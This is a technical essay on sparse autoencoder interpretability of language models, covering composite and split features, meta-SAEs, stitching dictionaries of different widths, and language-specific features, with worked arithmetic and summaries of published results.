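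A model can predict word endings better if it computes some combinations of letter and topic separately. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Port" and "Sort" after the first letter. In an article about harbours, "ort" should become more likely after " P" but not after " S". In an article about sorting algorithms, the reverse should hold. Adding a letter's contribution to a topic's contribution can't produce this pattern, for the same reason that no sum could pick out black circles and white triangles. The " P" variants are therefore better candidates for separate computations than the base64 digit feature, though the published evidence for them is thinner.

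But the narrow " P" feature doesn't need this explanation. The neurons receive the embedding of " P" as part of their input, so their activity will have something in common at every " P", whether or not the model uses it. Call the common part m, and the part that varies with context v. A dictionary with only one entry for " P" will learn roughly m plus the average v. With more entries, it can lower its error by learning m + v for each of the most common contexts. This would happen whether the model had a separate unit for each context or simply added a context direction to a letter direction.

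The shuffled model had even more single-token features than A/1, and they were more consistent, with some firing on the same token even at their weakest activations. *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) estimates that 35% to 45% of the features in one set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small, a trained model, mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Dooms and Wilhelm suspect that these features reflect token frequencies in the training text more than interesting behaviour inside the model.

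One of their results seems to contradict the " P" example. As dictionaries for GPT-2 small get wider, fewer different tokens strongly activate each feature, so features in the wide dictionaries look the most specific to single tokens. This may be because the test presented each token without any surrounding text. In that test, a feature for " P" in general and a feature for " P" in one kind of document could both respond only to " P".

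Deleting single-token features affects a model's output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* removed them from the activations of several models and measured the logit of the token that each feature represents. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary, the logit fell more than when comparable random features were removed. For " P", though, this test would measure whether the model expects another " P", while the puzzle is how it predicts the rest of the word. The effect also differed between kinds of SAE trained on the same model, so the importance of any one of these features depends partly on how the dictionary was made.

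## Coloured shapes: why sparsity can favour composite features

The variants of "the", like those of " P", may be sums of simpler directions. Till (2024) argued for this in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. Suppose a model has one direction for the word "the", one for mathematical prose and one for physics writing, with the three nearly at right angles to each other. When the model processes "the" in a mathematics paper, it adds the first two directions, and the SAE may learn their sum as a single feature.

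### What a composite saves

Take two directions e₁ and e₂ of length one, at right angles, both active with strength 1. The activation vector is e₁ + e₂. With one feature for each direction, L0 is 2 and L1 is 1 + 1 = 2. A composite feature must also have a direction of length one, so it points along (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and its activation has to be √2:

√2 × (e₁ + e₂)/√2 = e₁ + e₂

The reconstruction is identical, but the composite has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of √2, or about 1.41. With an L1 penalty, the composite lowers the loss by 0.59λ on every token where the two directions occur together.

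The saving grows with the number of properties in the sum, which is how Till explains feature splitting. A narrow dictionary has room only for a common combination such as "the" in mathematics. A wider one can add rarer combinations, such as "the" in topology. If the word, the field and the topic all have strength 1, the possible descriptions of "the" in a topology paper are:

| Active features | L0 | L1 |
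|---|---|---|
| "the", mathematics, topology | 3 | 3 |
| "the in mathematics", topology | 2 | 2.41 |
| "the in topology" | 1 | 1.73 |

Splitting could therefore continue as dictionaries widen, even if the model has no unit for "the in topology".

The composite takes up an entry that the SAE could have used for something else. In an example of Till's, two directions are common and often active together, a third is rare, and the dictionary has only three entries. The SAE may learn the first direction, the second and their sum, and leave out the third. Whether this lowers the loss depends on λ. Where the third direction occurs alone, leaving it out adds 1 to the squared error but saves a penalty of λ. With λ = 0.1, each omission costs 0.9 and each use of the composite saves 0.059. The SAE does better without the third direction if it is less than about a fifteenth as common as the pair. (This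 ignores a slight shrinkage of activations that the L1 penalty also causes.)

A wider dictionary might not recover the rare direction. The composite above fits exactly only when its two parts are equally strong. If their strengths are 1 and 0.5, it leaves a squared error of 0.125, which a second composite with its parts in that ratio would remove. Till expects some of the extra entries to be used for such variations. Two features for "the" in mathematics might then differ only in how mathematical the text is, and the boundary between them would be an artefact of the dictionary.

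The encoder must also keep the composite from firing when only one of its parts is present. If x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the two directions, and each is either 0 or 1, these features work:

f₁₂ = √2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

When both directions are present, only f₁₂ is active. This is a small case of feature absorption, because f₁ does not fire on the first direction wherever the second also occurs. The arrangement is also fragile, since none of the three features fires if both strengths are 0.5.

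### When separate features are sparser

Composites lose some of their advantage when several properties of the same kind are active at once. If there are n colours and n shapes, and k of each are active, base features need 2n entries, of which 2k are active. Composites need n² entries, one for each colour-shape pair, and k² of them are active, because every active colour pairs with every active shape.

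| k | L0, composites | L0, base features | L1, composites | L1, base features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | 4.24 | 6 |

If there are nine colours and nine shapes, with three of each active, an SAE could learn 81 composite features with an L0 of 9 or 18 base features with an L0 of 6. An SAE that controls L0 well should learn the base features.

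The L1 columns show that an L1 penalty still favours composites however many properties are active. Each of the k² composites needs an activation of only √2/k, so their total is √2k, which is always less than the 2k of the base features. The L0 comparison assumes that every matching composite fires. Two would be enough, because "red circle" and "green square" add up to the same vector as all four pairs of those colours and shapes. But an ordinary encoder computes each feature separately, and it has just as much evidence for "red square" as for "red circle".

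The number of entries counts against composites under either measure. Each token is exactly one word or word fragment, so k = 1 for that group, which is the best case for composites. But 10,000 tokens in 100 subjects would require a million composite features, compared with 10,100 base features. An SAE could have room for composites only for the most common tokens. The variants that Bricken and colleagues found are for very common tokens, though separate computations would produce the same pattern.

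A commenter on Till's post extended the argument to an SAE with unlimited width and training data, which could achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. The commenter still preferred too much splitting to too little, because researchers can trace a computation through split features. Till agreed with most of this but worried that the rarer features might be missing altogether, even as parts of composites.

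### Tests on data with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so researchers have tested SAEs on artificial data. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) used what amounts to two colours and two shapes. Each input has one colour and one shape, and the four pairs are equally common. A tiny network compresses each input from four values to two numbers, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The team trained SAEs on these pairs of numbers, with five runs for each of 25 combinations of learning rate and λ.

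When the colour and shape in an input had the same strength, the SAEs strongly favoured composites. At the setting the team examined most closely, only one run in five found any base features. When the two strengths varied independently, the SAEs learned almost perfect composites at nearly every setting. The team then changed the data so that 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. More SAEs found base features, but no learning rate or λ made them do so reliably.

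These results are weaker evidence about language models than they may seem. A two-by-two table has as many pairs as base properties, so composites take no extra entries. The experiments also set k to 1. A commenter pointed out that, because the strengths in the first data set were equal, every input lay on one of the two diagonals between the axes, so the diagonals were the natural description of the data. Anders agreed that its true features were not the ones the team had intended. The team expects SAEs to find base features in larger tables, where each pair is much rarer than the properties in it.

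Till suggested adding a penalty for features with similar directions. The penalty didn't help in the two-by-two case, because the four composites are the four base directions turned by 45 degrees, so they are just as far apart. With one version of the penalty, some features even collapsed onto each other.

The penalty may still be useful in larger models. Another commenter on Till's post found that the features of Bloom's SAE for layer 10 of GPT-2 small were much closer to their nearest neighbours than random directions would be. In a quick test on a one-layer model, a variant of the penalty lowered the reconstruction score only from 0.846 to 0.828, at a similar L0. Much of the similarity between features in that dictionary was apparently unnecessary for good reconstruction, though this doesn't show that the new features were base features. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes OrtSAE, a later method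 with a similar penalty. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists "red triangle" features among the typical effects of sparsity, and notes that a mixture of simpler directions can often approximate a real SAE feature.

### Too few active features

Mixing can occur even when the dictionary has the right number of entries. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated vectors from five directions, each active 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first direction tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. (L0 in this kind of SAE is an average over a batch of inputs, so it need not be a whole number.) Training moved the SAE away from the correct solution, and the features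 for the other four directions each came to include some of the first. When the first direction tended to be absent when the others were present, those features came to include a negative amount of it.

Mixing directions happens here because it lowers the reconstruction error. In a larger test, with 50 directions and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to 5 active features had a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. An SAE that can't activate a feature for every direction present does better if the features it activates also include directions that tend to occur with them. Every feature in that SAE was mixed. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many features were still correct.

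This undermines the usual way of comparing SAEs, which favours the one with the lowest error at a given L0, because that method would have rejected the correct dictionary. The mixtures are also messier than "red circle". A feature for physics text might contain a little of "equation" and a negative amount of "recipe", rather than firing only on a neat combination of properties.

For a language model, the correct L0 is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for it in layers of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by measuring how much a typical inactive feature overlaps with the activation vectors. This overlap is large when features contain bits of many properties. The overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that value were also the best at detecting concepts. Values below 100 are very common in public catalogues. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope also stay below 200, though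 the best value may differ for those models.

### Unseen combinations

A dictionary of base features should be able to describe a new combination of familiar properties, while a dictionary of composites would have no entry for it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on such combinations in artificial data. One property occurred only with properties from the first half of a list in training, and only with those from the second half in the test. A simple classifier then predicted from the SAE's features whether the property's strength was above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

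The task is solvable. The team reached about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, for lists of 50 to 10,000 properties, by using the true directions and a slow search for the best sparse description of each vector. But SAE features gave no consistent advantage over a classifier trained on the raw activation vectors.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which part of the SAE was at fault by keeping its dictionary and replacing its encoder with the slow search. This hardly helped, so the main problem was the dictionary's directions. More training data didn't close the gap either. An older method, which alternates between searching and improving the dictionary, reached 92% on lists of up to 500 properties, compared with 83% for the raw vectors. But it too learned poor directions when the list had thousands of properties.

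Wrong directions need not be composites of two properties, since the mixtures that a low L0 produces could fail in the same way. The evidence from language is also indirect. On eight ordinary text classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, the older method averaged 95.8% and the SAE 94.6%, but those tasks don't withhold any combinations. The team knows of no public benchmark that withholds combinations of concepts in natural text. One could make a small version by training an SAE on text with every "the" in topology papers left out, then checking whether features for "the" and for topology both fire on the omitted cases.

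### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even an SAE that recovered the directions behind its data might not show how a model works. Some critics argue that the activations at one layer can't reveal which description of them later layers use. They distinguish features of the activations, which capture patterns in the vectors, from features of the model, which are the quantities its computations use.

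Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four entries will still tend to learn the four combinations. The opposite error is possible with nine colours and nine shapes. The model might use all 81 combinations because they are convenient for a later computation, while an SAE that controls L0 learns the 18 base features. In both cases the SAE finds the sparser description, which may not be the one the model uses.

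Other researchers have replied that the vectors alone can reveal a grid of colours and shapes, since the step from blue to red is the same for squares as for circles. The critics accept this, but a grid in the activations may not affect what the model does next.

A different reply is that the choice of description hardly matters. Red squares and red circles together make up everything red, so their combined effects should equal the effect of "red", and people could understand the model using either description. The critics answer that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations with no error. Researchers train SAEs to find units that make the computation easier to follow, and a description that spreads one simple step over many features does not do that.

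Interventions are a better test, although a direction that is merely close to the model's own will have similar effects. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) proposes removing features separately and in groups, and measuring whether the effects add up. If removing "the" and physics together had a different effect from the sum of removing each alone, later layers would be combining them non-additively.

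### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

A model could also use both levels of description. For example, it might represent 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional space spanned by 50 attributes such as size, furriness and tail length, with each animal a mixture of these attributes. Some later computations might use the elephant direction, for example to recall facts about elephants, while others use the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. Both the animals and the attributes would then be features of the model.

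No dictionary can include all 1,050 features and give each one the activation that the model's computations read. An elephant's vector equals both the elephant feature at full strength and the sum of the elephant's attributes at full strength, so using both would produce twice the vector. Halving every activation corrects the total, but a computation that reads only the elephant direction would seem to get half its input from 50 attributes.

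Dropping either the animals or the attributes from the dictionary doesn't solve the problem. If only the animals remain, a computation that uses size seems to depend on a thousand of them. Keeping only the attributes makes every fact about elephants depend on a long combination of attributes.

One objection is that the dictionary should list attributes, because an elephant in this model is just a bundle of them, as a red triangle is just red plus triangle. The model has no separate label for elephants, so it couldn't distinguish an elephant from a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. Defenders of the example reply that the elephant direction is still special if some computations respond specifically to it, since those computations would be hard to recognise in a description that used only attributes. The model can also add "tiny" to "elephant" with little interference, because two typical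 directions in 50 dimensions have a cosine similarity of only about 1/√50, or 0.14.

Which list an SAE learns may depend on what else its dictionary has to cover. If animals were the model's only subject, a wide dictionary could have an entry for every species. But a language model also has to represent Latin grammar, computer code and much else, so an SAE may not have room for a thousand animal entries and might do better with the 50 attributes.

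The example also matters for "the", because a sum of directions in one layer can act as a single unit in a later computation. Till suggested testing whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is roughly a combination of the "the" and mathematics directions. Even if it is, the next layer could have a neuron that fires only when both are present.

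## San Francisco and Einstein: what wider dictionaries add and what their features are made of

If a variant is a composite, a wider dictionary can add an entry for it without adding any information. It may also add features for things that a narrower dictionary left out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) seem to have found both kinds of addition in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from Anthropic. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model.

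| Width | Live features | Features for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 12 million | 11 |

A feature counts as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The San Francisco features in the wider dictionaries have similar directions to the original but more specific meanings. Some of these extra features could stand for separate places, since the features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio. A feature for "San Francisco" in sports reports, by contrast, would be a context variant.

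The two wider dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features in the same neighbourhood. The narrowest dictionary has no counterpart there, and even its closest features seem unrelated.

Each dictionary has roughly one San Francisco feature per million live features. One city and three dictionaries are too few to establish a trend, but nothing here suggests that the widest dictionary has found all the model's San Francisco features.

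### How common a concept must be

Templeton and colleagues also looked at which concepts have their own feature. They took 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name occurs in text like the SAE's training data. To check for a feature, they gave the model a prompt that mentioned the concept and had Sonnet label the five features most active on the last token. A person then judged whether any label identified that concept.

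A name had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live features. This frequency was about once in a million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and once in 12 million for the widest. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live features. The number of live features in the widest dictionary is uncertain, because something that occurs once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of being absent from a sample of 10 million. Some working features may therefore have been counted as dead.

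The rule would help explain why "the" has so many variants if it also holds for combinations of a word and a subject, which the team did not test. "The" makes up roughly 4% of tokens, so its uses within a subject that accounts for a thousandth of all text make up about one in 25,000 tokens overall. Under the rule, a dictionary with 25,000 live features would have an even chance of including that combination, though it would be too small to include most cities.

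Wider dictionaries also have features that fire less often, as *Llama Scope* (2024) reports for Llama 3.1 8B. This is mostly arithmetic, because if 50 features are active on every token, the average feature in a dictionary of N features fires on 50/N of tokens. That is 0.15% of tokens for 32,768 features and 0.04% for 131,072. Lower frequencies therefore don't show that the features are more faithful to the model.

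Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60% of them, even in the widest dictionary. The dictionary may still represent the others, because several broader features can together identify something that has no feature of its own. In Templeton and colleagues' example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to specify New York City. When a wider dictionary gains a New York City feature, it may only be replacing such a combination with a single feature.

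### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, devised a way to distinguish features of a wider dictionary that add new information from those that repackage what a narrower one already captures. They define canonical units as a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Their eight main dictionaries cover layer 8 of GPT-2 small and double in width from 768 to 98,304.

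Stitching inserts a feature from a wide dictionary into a narrow one. The feature keeps its own encoder, so it fires on the same tokens as before, and its contribution f·d joins the narrow dictionary's sum. (The team also mixes the two dictionaries' offsets, which are almost identical.) Let r be the error that the narrow dictionary leaves on a token. The insertion changes the squared error by

‖r − f d‖² − ‖r‖² = f² − 2f (r · d)

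This is negative only if r · d is more than f/2, so the new feature helps only if the narrow dictionary has missed more than half of what that feature adds. If f is 4 and the narrow dictionary has missed 3 units along d, the squared error falls by 8. If it has missed only 1 unit, the squared error rises by 8 because the sum now contains too much of d.

Trying every combination of features would take too long, so the team first sorted them by direction. They compared each wide feature with all the narrow ones and took the highest cosine similarity. Features above 0.7 are "reconstruction" features, which resemble something the narrow dictionary already has, and the others are "novel". Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, inserted each feature of the 1,536-wide dictionary into the 768-wide one by itself:

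| Group | Features | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 879 | 281 | 598 |

Novel features make up 43% of this dictionary, compared with the general figure of about 35% that Bussmann and Leask give. One novel feature fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the narrow dictionary, a feature for words like "suggest" and "note", has a similarity of only 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" feature fires, the narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the wide dictionary's is 0.29 higher. By contrast, a feature for "with" is nearly a copy of one in the narrow dictionary (similarity 0.99).

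Adding all 657 novel features lowered the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%. The wide dictionary's error is 18% below the narrow dictionary's original error, so the novel features account for roughly half of its advantage. Differences between training runs can't explain most of the novel features, because Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match above 0.7 when they compared dictionaries of equal width.

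The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Almost a third of the reconstruction features lowered the error, and Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary. The team moved it to 0.4 for two dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 2B, so the share of novel features is hard to compare between models.

Reconstruction features have to replace existing features rather than be added alongside them. The team linked every narrow feature to the wide features with a similarity above 0.7, then swapped each connected group all at once. Most swaps raised the error slightly, but almost all lowered L0, as expected if the new features express much the same information with fewer active entries.

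Bussmann and Leask then built stitched dictionaries, which collect the novel features from successive widths and leave out the reconstruction features. After they retrained the directions, a stitched dictionary with 40,214 features had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. The comparison isn't fair, since the stitched dictionaries activate far more features per token. One with 10,485 features activated about 110 per token (its L0), compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288. Still, the result suggests that many features in a wide dictionary serve to reduce the number of active features, as the sparsity penalty encourages.

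### Features with more than one parent

Leask and colleagues found, as Bricken and colleagues had, that some features in a wide dictionary have several parents in a narrower one. For example, "blue square" would have both "blue" and "square" as parents.

The strength of this evidence depends on the angle between the parents. If two parents are at right angles, an equal sum of them has a similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.707, with each. A feature can exceed 0.7 with both only if the parents together account for at least 98% of its squared length (0.7² + 0.7²), so it must be almost exactly their sum. But if the parents are similar to each other, a third feature can be close to both without combining two distinct properties. Leask and colleagues accordingly describe these features as interpolations or compositions. An interpolation between neighbours could also arise when a dictionary divides a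 continuous range among several features.

The similarity threshold can also count composite features as novel. An equally weighted sum of three perpendicular directions has a similarity of only 0.577 with each. If a narrow dictionary had separate features for "the", mathematics and topology, a wider dictionary's feature for "the in topology" could therefore count as novel even if it only combined those three. The insertion test can detect some of these sums, because adding one raises the error wherever the narrow dictionary has already reconstructed all three parts. Of the 657 novel features, 628 lowered the error, so few can be sums of this kind unless the narrow dictionary often left some of the parts inactive.

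### What Einstein is made of

To look for composites more directly, Leask and colleagues trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 small dictionary instead of on activation vectors. It was trained to approximate each direction by combining about four of its 2,304 entries, or meta-features.

Bart, Michael and Patrick, in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, an earlier post by three of the same researchers, give the weights for a feature that is active on references to Albert Einstein. They also list the most similar features in an ordinary dictionary of 3,072 features:

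| Meta-feature | Weight | Counterpart among the six closest ordinary features | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | Science and scientists | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Prominent figures | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | The Moon, asteroids and spacecraft | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | Germany and Germans | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | None | – |
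| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | None | – |

The other two ordinary features in the top six respond to economics, mathematics or physics, and to organisations such as Wikileaks and Airbnb.

None of the similarities is close to 0.7, so the Einstein feature would count as novel relative to this dictionary under the stitching rule, even though the meta-SAE decomposes it into familiar parts. A feature can evidently add information and still share much of its direction with others.

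The six meta-features also capture only part of the Einstein direction. If they were at right angles to each other, their weights would account for about 37% of its squared length (0.31² + 0.30² and so on), though overlaps between them could raise that figure. Across the whole dictionary, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. This is far above chance, since four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would typically account for well under 10% of a vector with GPT-2 small's 768 entries. But the unexplained 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Bart and colleagues make the same point and add that the remainder might be decomposable too.

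Other decompositions look partly sensible. The feature for rugby splits into meta-features for sports, leagues, Ireland, activities and words starting with R. The one for the Android operating system splits into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities. To test the decompositions more broadly, Leask and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the labels of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature's own label out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 features, while guessing would be right 20% of the time. But the four wrong labels came from random features, so knowing the rough topic would often have been enough to pick the right one.

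One example is close to the variants of "the". A dictionary of 24,576 features has a general feature for "talk", which splits into seven at the next width. Bart and colleagues trained another meta-SAE on all eight dictionaries at once, and it described several of the new features as "talking or speaking" plus something else:

| Feature | Added to "talking or speaking" |
|---|---|
| "Talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
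| "Talk" as the first word of a sentence | Imperative verbs |
| "Talk" in phrases like "let's talk about" | "Let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "Talking" as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; explicit language |

This looks like a word combined with a grammatical context, but the researchers suspect that the shared part is largely due to the meta-SAE's training data. The general "talk" direction recurs in dictionaries of several widths, so the meta-SAE was trained on it repeatedly and was more likely to learn an entry for it.

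A similar bias affects any word with many variants. An ordinary SAE is trained on each concept as often as it occurs in text, whereas a meta-SAE gives every direction equal weight. A reader pointed out this difference in the discussion of the post, and a reply suggested that training a meta-SAE adds pressure to learn concepts that split into many features. A hundred variants of "the" would count as a hundred similar examples, so a meta-SAE would probably learn a "the" direction from them even if the model computed each variant separately.

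### Whether the model composes these directions

Bart and colleagues argue that a model processing "Einstein" probably also represents German origin, physics and fame. Those properties always accompany Einstein, so the sparsest solution is one feature that represents them all. On this account, the activation vector contains these properties separately, and the SAE has merged them.

The same geometry could arise without merging. A feature for Einstein and a feature for science may have similar directions only because both make words such as "physics" and "theory" more likely. A meta-SAE could then find a "science" component in the Einstein feature even if the model had learned the Einstein direction as a unit and later layers never used that component separately.

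Another objection in the discussion was that one could train a smaller, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal dictionary, as long as it could ignore rare events or properties with little penalty. The reply was that the features of an ideal dictionary would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. The person replying thought this standard might be neither possible nor desirable to meet. Under it, if a model gave physicists similar directions because they have similar properties, a dictionary with an entry for each physicist could not be ideal.

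The design of the SAE also affects how decomposable its directions are. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares ordinary SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations by itself. In the largest dictionaries, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. As the dictionaries widened, the ordinary ones shared more structure, while the Matryoshka ones stayed about the same. SAE training evidently creates some of the overlap between features. The 42% still explained in the Matryoshka directions could come from the model or from pressures that both designs share.

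*MetaSAEs* penalised an SAE during training whenever a meta-SAE could easily rebuild its directions. On GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between the firing of different features by 7.5% but raised the reconstruction error by 9.3%. Scores for automatic labels rose from 0.230 to 0.248, though only 51.6% of features scored better than their counterparts in the ordinary dictionary. A stronger penalty made both the correlations and the error worse, which the paper attributes to forcing directions apart even where their similarity reflected something real.

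The penalty also produced new context variants. The ordinary dictionary had one feature for "too", while the penalised one had separate features for "too hot" and "me too". "Let" split into three features, for "let's go", "let me now turn to" and giving permission. A penalty on composites should discourage splits that only add a context to a word, so these variants may reflect different meanings, more like "die" in German and English than "the" in physics and mathematics. The paper also grants that Einstein may deserve its own feature even though it can be decomposed.

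Interventions can test whether later layers respond to a feature's parts. Bart and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small's predictions about Tokyo. Replacing the Tokyo feature with the Paris feature changed the preferred country, language, continent and currency together. They then removed three of Tokyo's meta-features and added one for words typical of Romance languages. This changed the preferred language to French and the currency to the euro, but the preferred country and continent were still Japan and Asia.

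This edit was not fully selective. The model made "Japan" about 330 times as likely as "France" before the edit, but only 2.7 times as likely afterwards. Adding a meta-feature for the letters "-us" instead made the model place Tokyo in France but still in Asia, a result the researchers could not explain satisfactorily. They found these edits by testing all 256 combinations of four possible removals and four possible additions, so a few useful ones could appear by luck.

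*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* offers broader evidence on how the effects of features combine. It measured the model's response to each prompt with different subsets of the 16 most active features kept or removed, then checked how much of the variation a sum of the features' individual effects could explain. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the sum explained more of the variation for SAE features than for random rotations of them, which are mixtures that span the same space. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral 7B, the sum typically left 2% of the variation unexplained for the SAE features and 12% for the mixtures.

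The rotations are an essential control because, if the rest of the model responded linearly, effects would add up exactly for any set of directions. The results suggest that SAE features are better units than arbitrary mixtures. They don't show whether Einstein or its parts are better units, because the rotations were random and didn't test meaningful alternatives such as "German" and "scientist". A direct test would remove each part of the Einstein direction in turn, including the unexplained remainder, and check whether any part has its own consistent effect across other scientists and other Germans.

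Some of the disagreement is about the level of explanation, as with the elephants and their attributes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat a unit as atomic if a given explanation doesn't break it down further, so Einstein could be atomic in one account of the model and composite in another.

Leask and colleagues doubt that any single dictionary width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. They acknowledge that their methods don't identify the right units or the right width, and that they studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as Sonnet's. Bart and colleagues add that a meta-SAE as wide as the original dictionary would just learn the same features again. They would not be surprised if meta-features were no more atomic than the features of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

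### What one adjective changes

If features behaved like a list of properties, a yellow shovel would have the features of a shovel plus some for yellow. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a ...", recorded which features were active on the noun, and then added up to five compatible adjectives one at a time. Their main measure is the share of the noun's original features that become inactive. If 50 features are active on "shovel" and 15 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the loss is 30%.

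The loss was typically 20% to 60%. It grew with the number of adjectives and was often larger in deeper layers, where a single adjective removed about half of the features. The pattern was broadly similar for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

On artificial data with known directions, by contrast, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept each direction's features when two directions were active together. Those directions occurred independently of each other, unlike the properties of real objects. TopK SAEs, which include the GPT-2 small dictionaries but not those for Gemma 3, inevitably lose some features because each newly active feature must displace another.

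Composites could cause some of this loss through feature absorption, for example if a feature for yellow objects fired in place of a more general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss, because Gemma's dictionaries use a training method that reduces absorption and show much the same pattern as the others. But the dictionaries trained without that method all belong to other language models, so the comparison can't separate the method's effect from differences between models. A better test would compare dictionaries trained with and without the method on the same layer.

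The researchers also considered interference, in which adding new directions happens to push existing features below their thresholds. When they added random feature directions to a noun's vector, some layers of the Gemma models lost features at similar rates. But the random directions did not reproduce the rise with depth, so interference is probably only part of the explanation.

The model's own processing may matter too. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost features had been detectable at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the information apparently weakened or moved elsewhere as the model processed the phrase. The measure is also strict, because it counts a feature as lost even if it was barely active to begin with.

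Some losses may be appropriate, because a feature for a noun straight after an article, as in "a shovel", should switch off when an adjective comes between them. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. But later adjectives removed more features even though the noun already followed an adjective, so this change in grammar can't fully explain the losses. If someone listed the features for "shovel" from the bare noun, many of them would be inactive in "old yellow shovel".

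## One idea in several languages

Translating a phrase, unlike adding an adjective to it, replaces every word but keeps the meaning, so it can show whether a feature responds to an idea or to the words for it. The opposite case also occurs, where words in different languages share a spelling but have unrelated meanings.

"Die" is an article in German and a verb in English, so one would expect it to have separate features, although a sum of two base features could handle many cases. Suppose the model adds a contribution for the token "die" to one for the language of the text. The token could raise the logits of both "Frau" and "young", and the language contribution would then favour the word from that language. The sum fails on tokens that both languages use, such as the full stop. English sentences often end with "die", but German ones almost never do. To make a full stop unlikely after the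 German "die", the contribution for German would have to make it unlikely after every German word. A separate feature for the German article avoids this problem.

A model could represent "bridge", "pont" and "мост" with a separate feature for each language or with one shared feature. Templeton and colleagues found a shared feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the dictionary. Another feature is shared across programming languages. It responds to coding errors in Python, C and Scheme but not to spelling mistakes in English prose.

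The bridge test was only a basic check, on a feature the team had chosen for its clear meaning. The dictionary could also contain features for the bridge in Russian or Japanese that are active alongside the shared one. A landmark is also an easy case because it is the same object in every language, whereas the uses of a word like "small" vary.

### Features for a whole language

Some features do belong to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for them with translations of the same sentences into ten languages. They scored each feature for each language L as follows:

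ν = (mean activation in L) − (average of the mean activations in the other nine languages)

In Gemma 2 2B, one feature usually scored far above the rest for each language. For example, feature 13788 in layer 10 is strongly active on Chinese and nearly inactive on the other nine languages.

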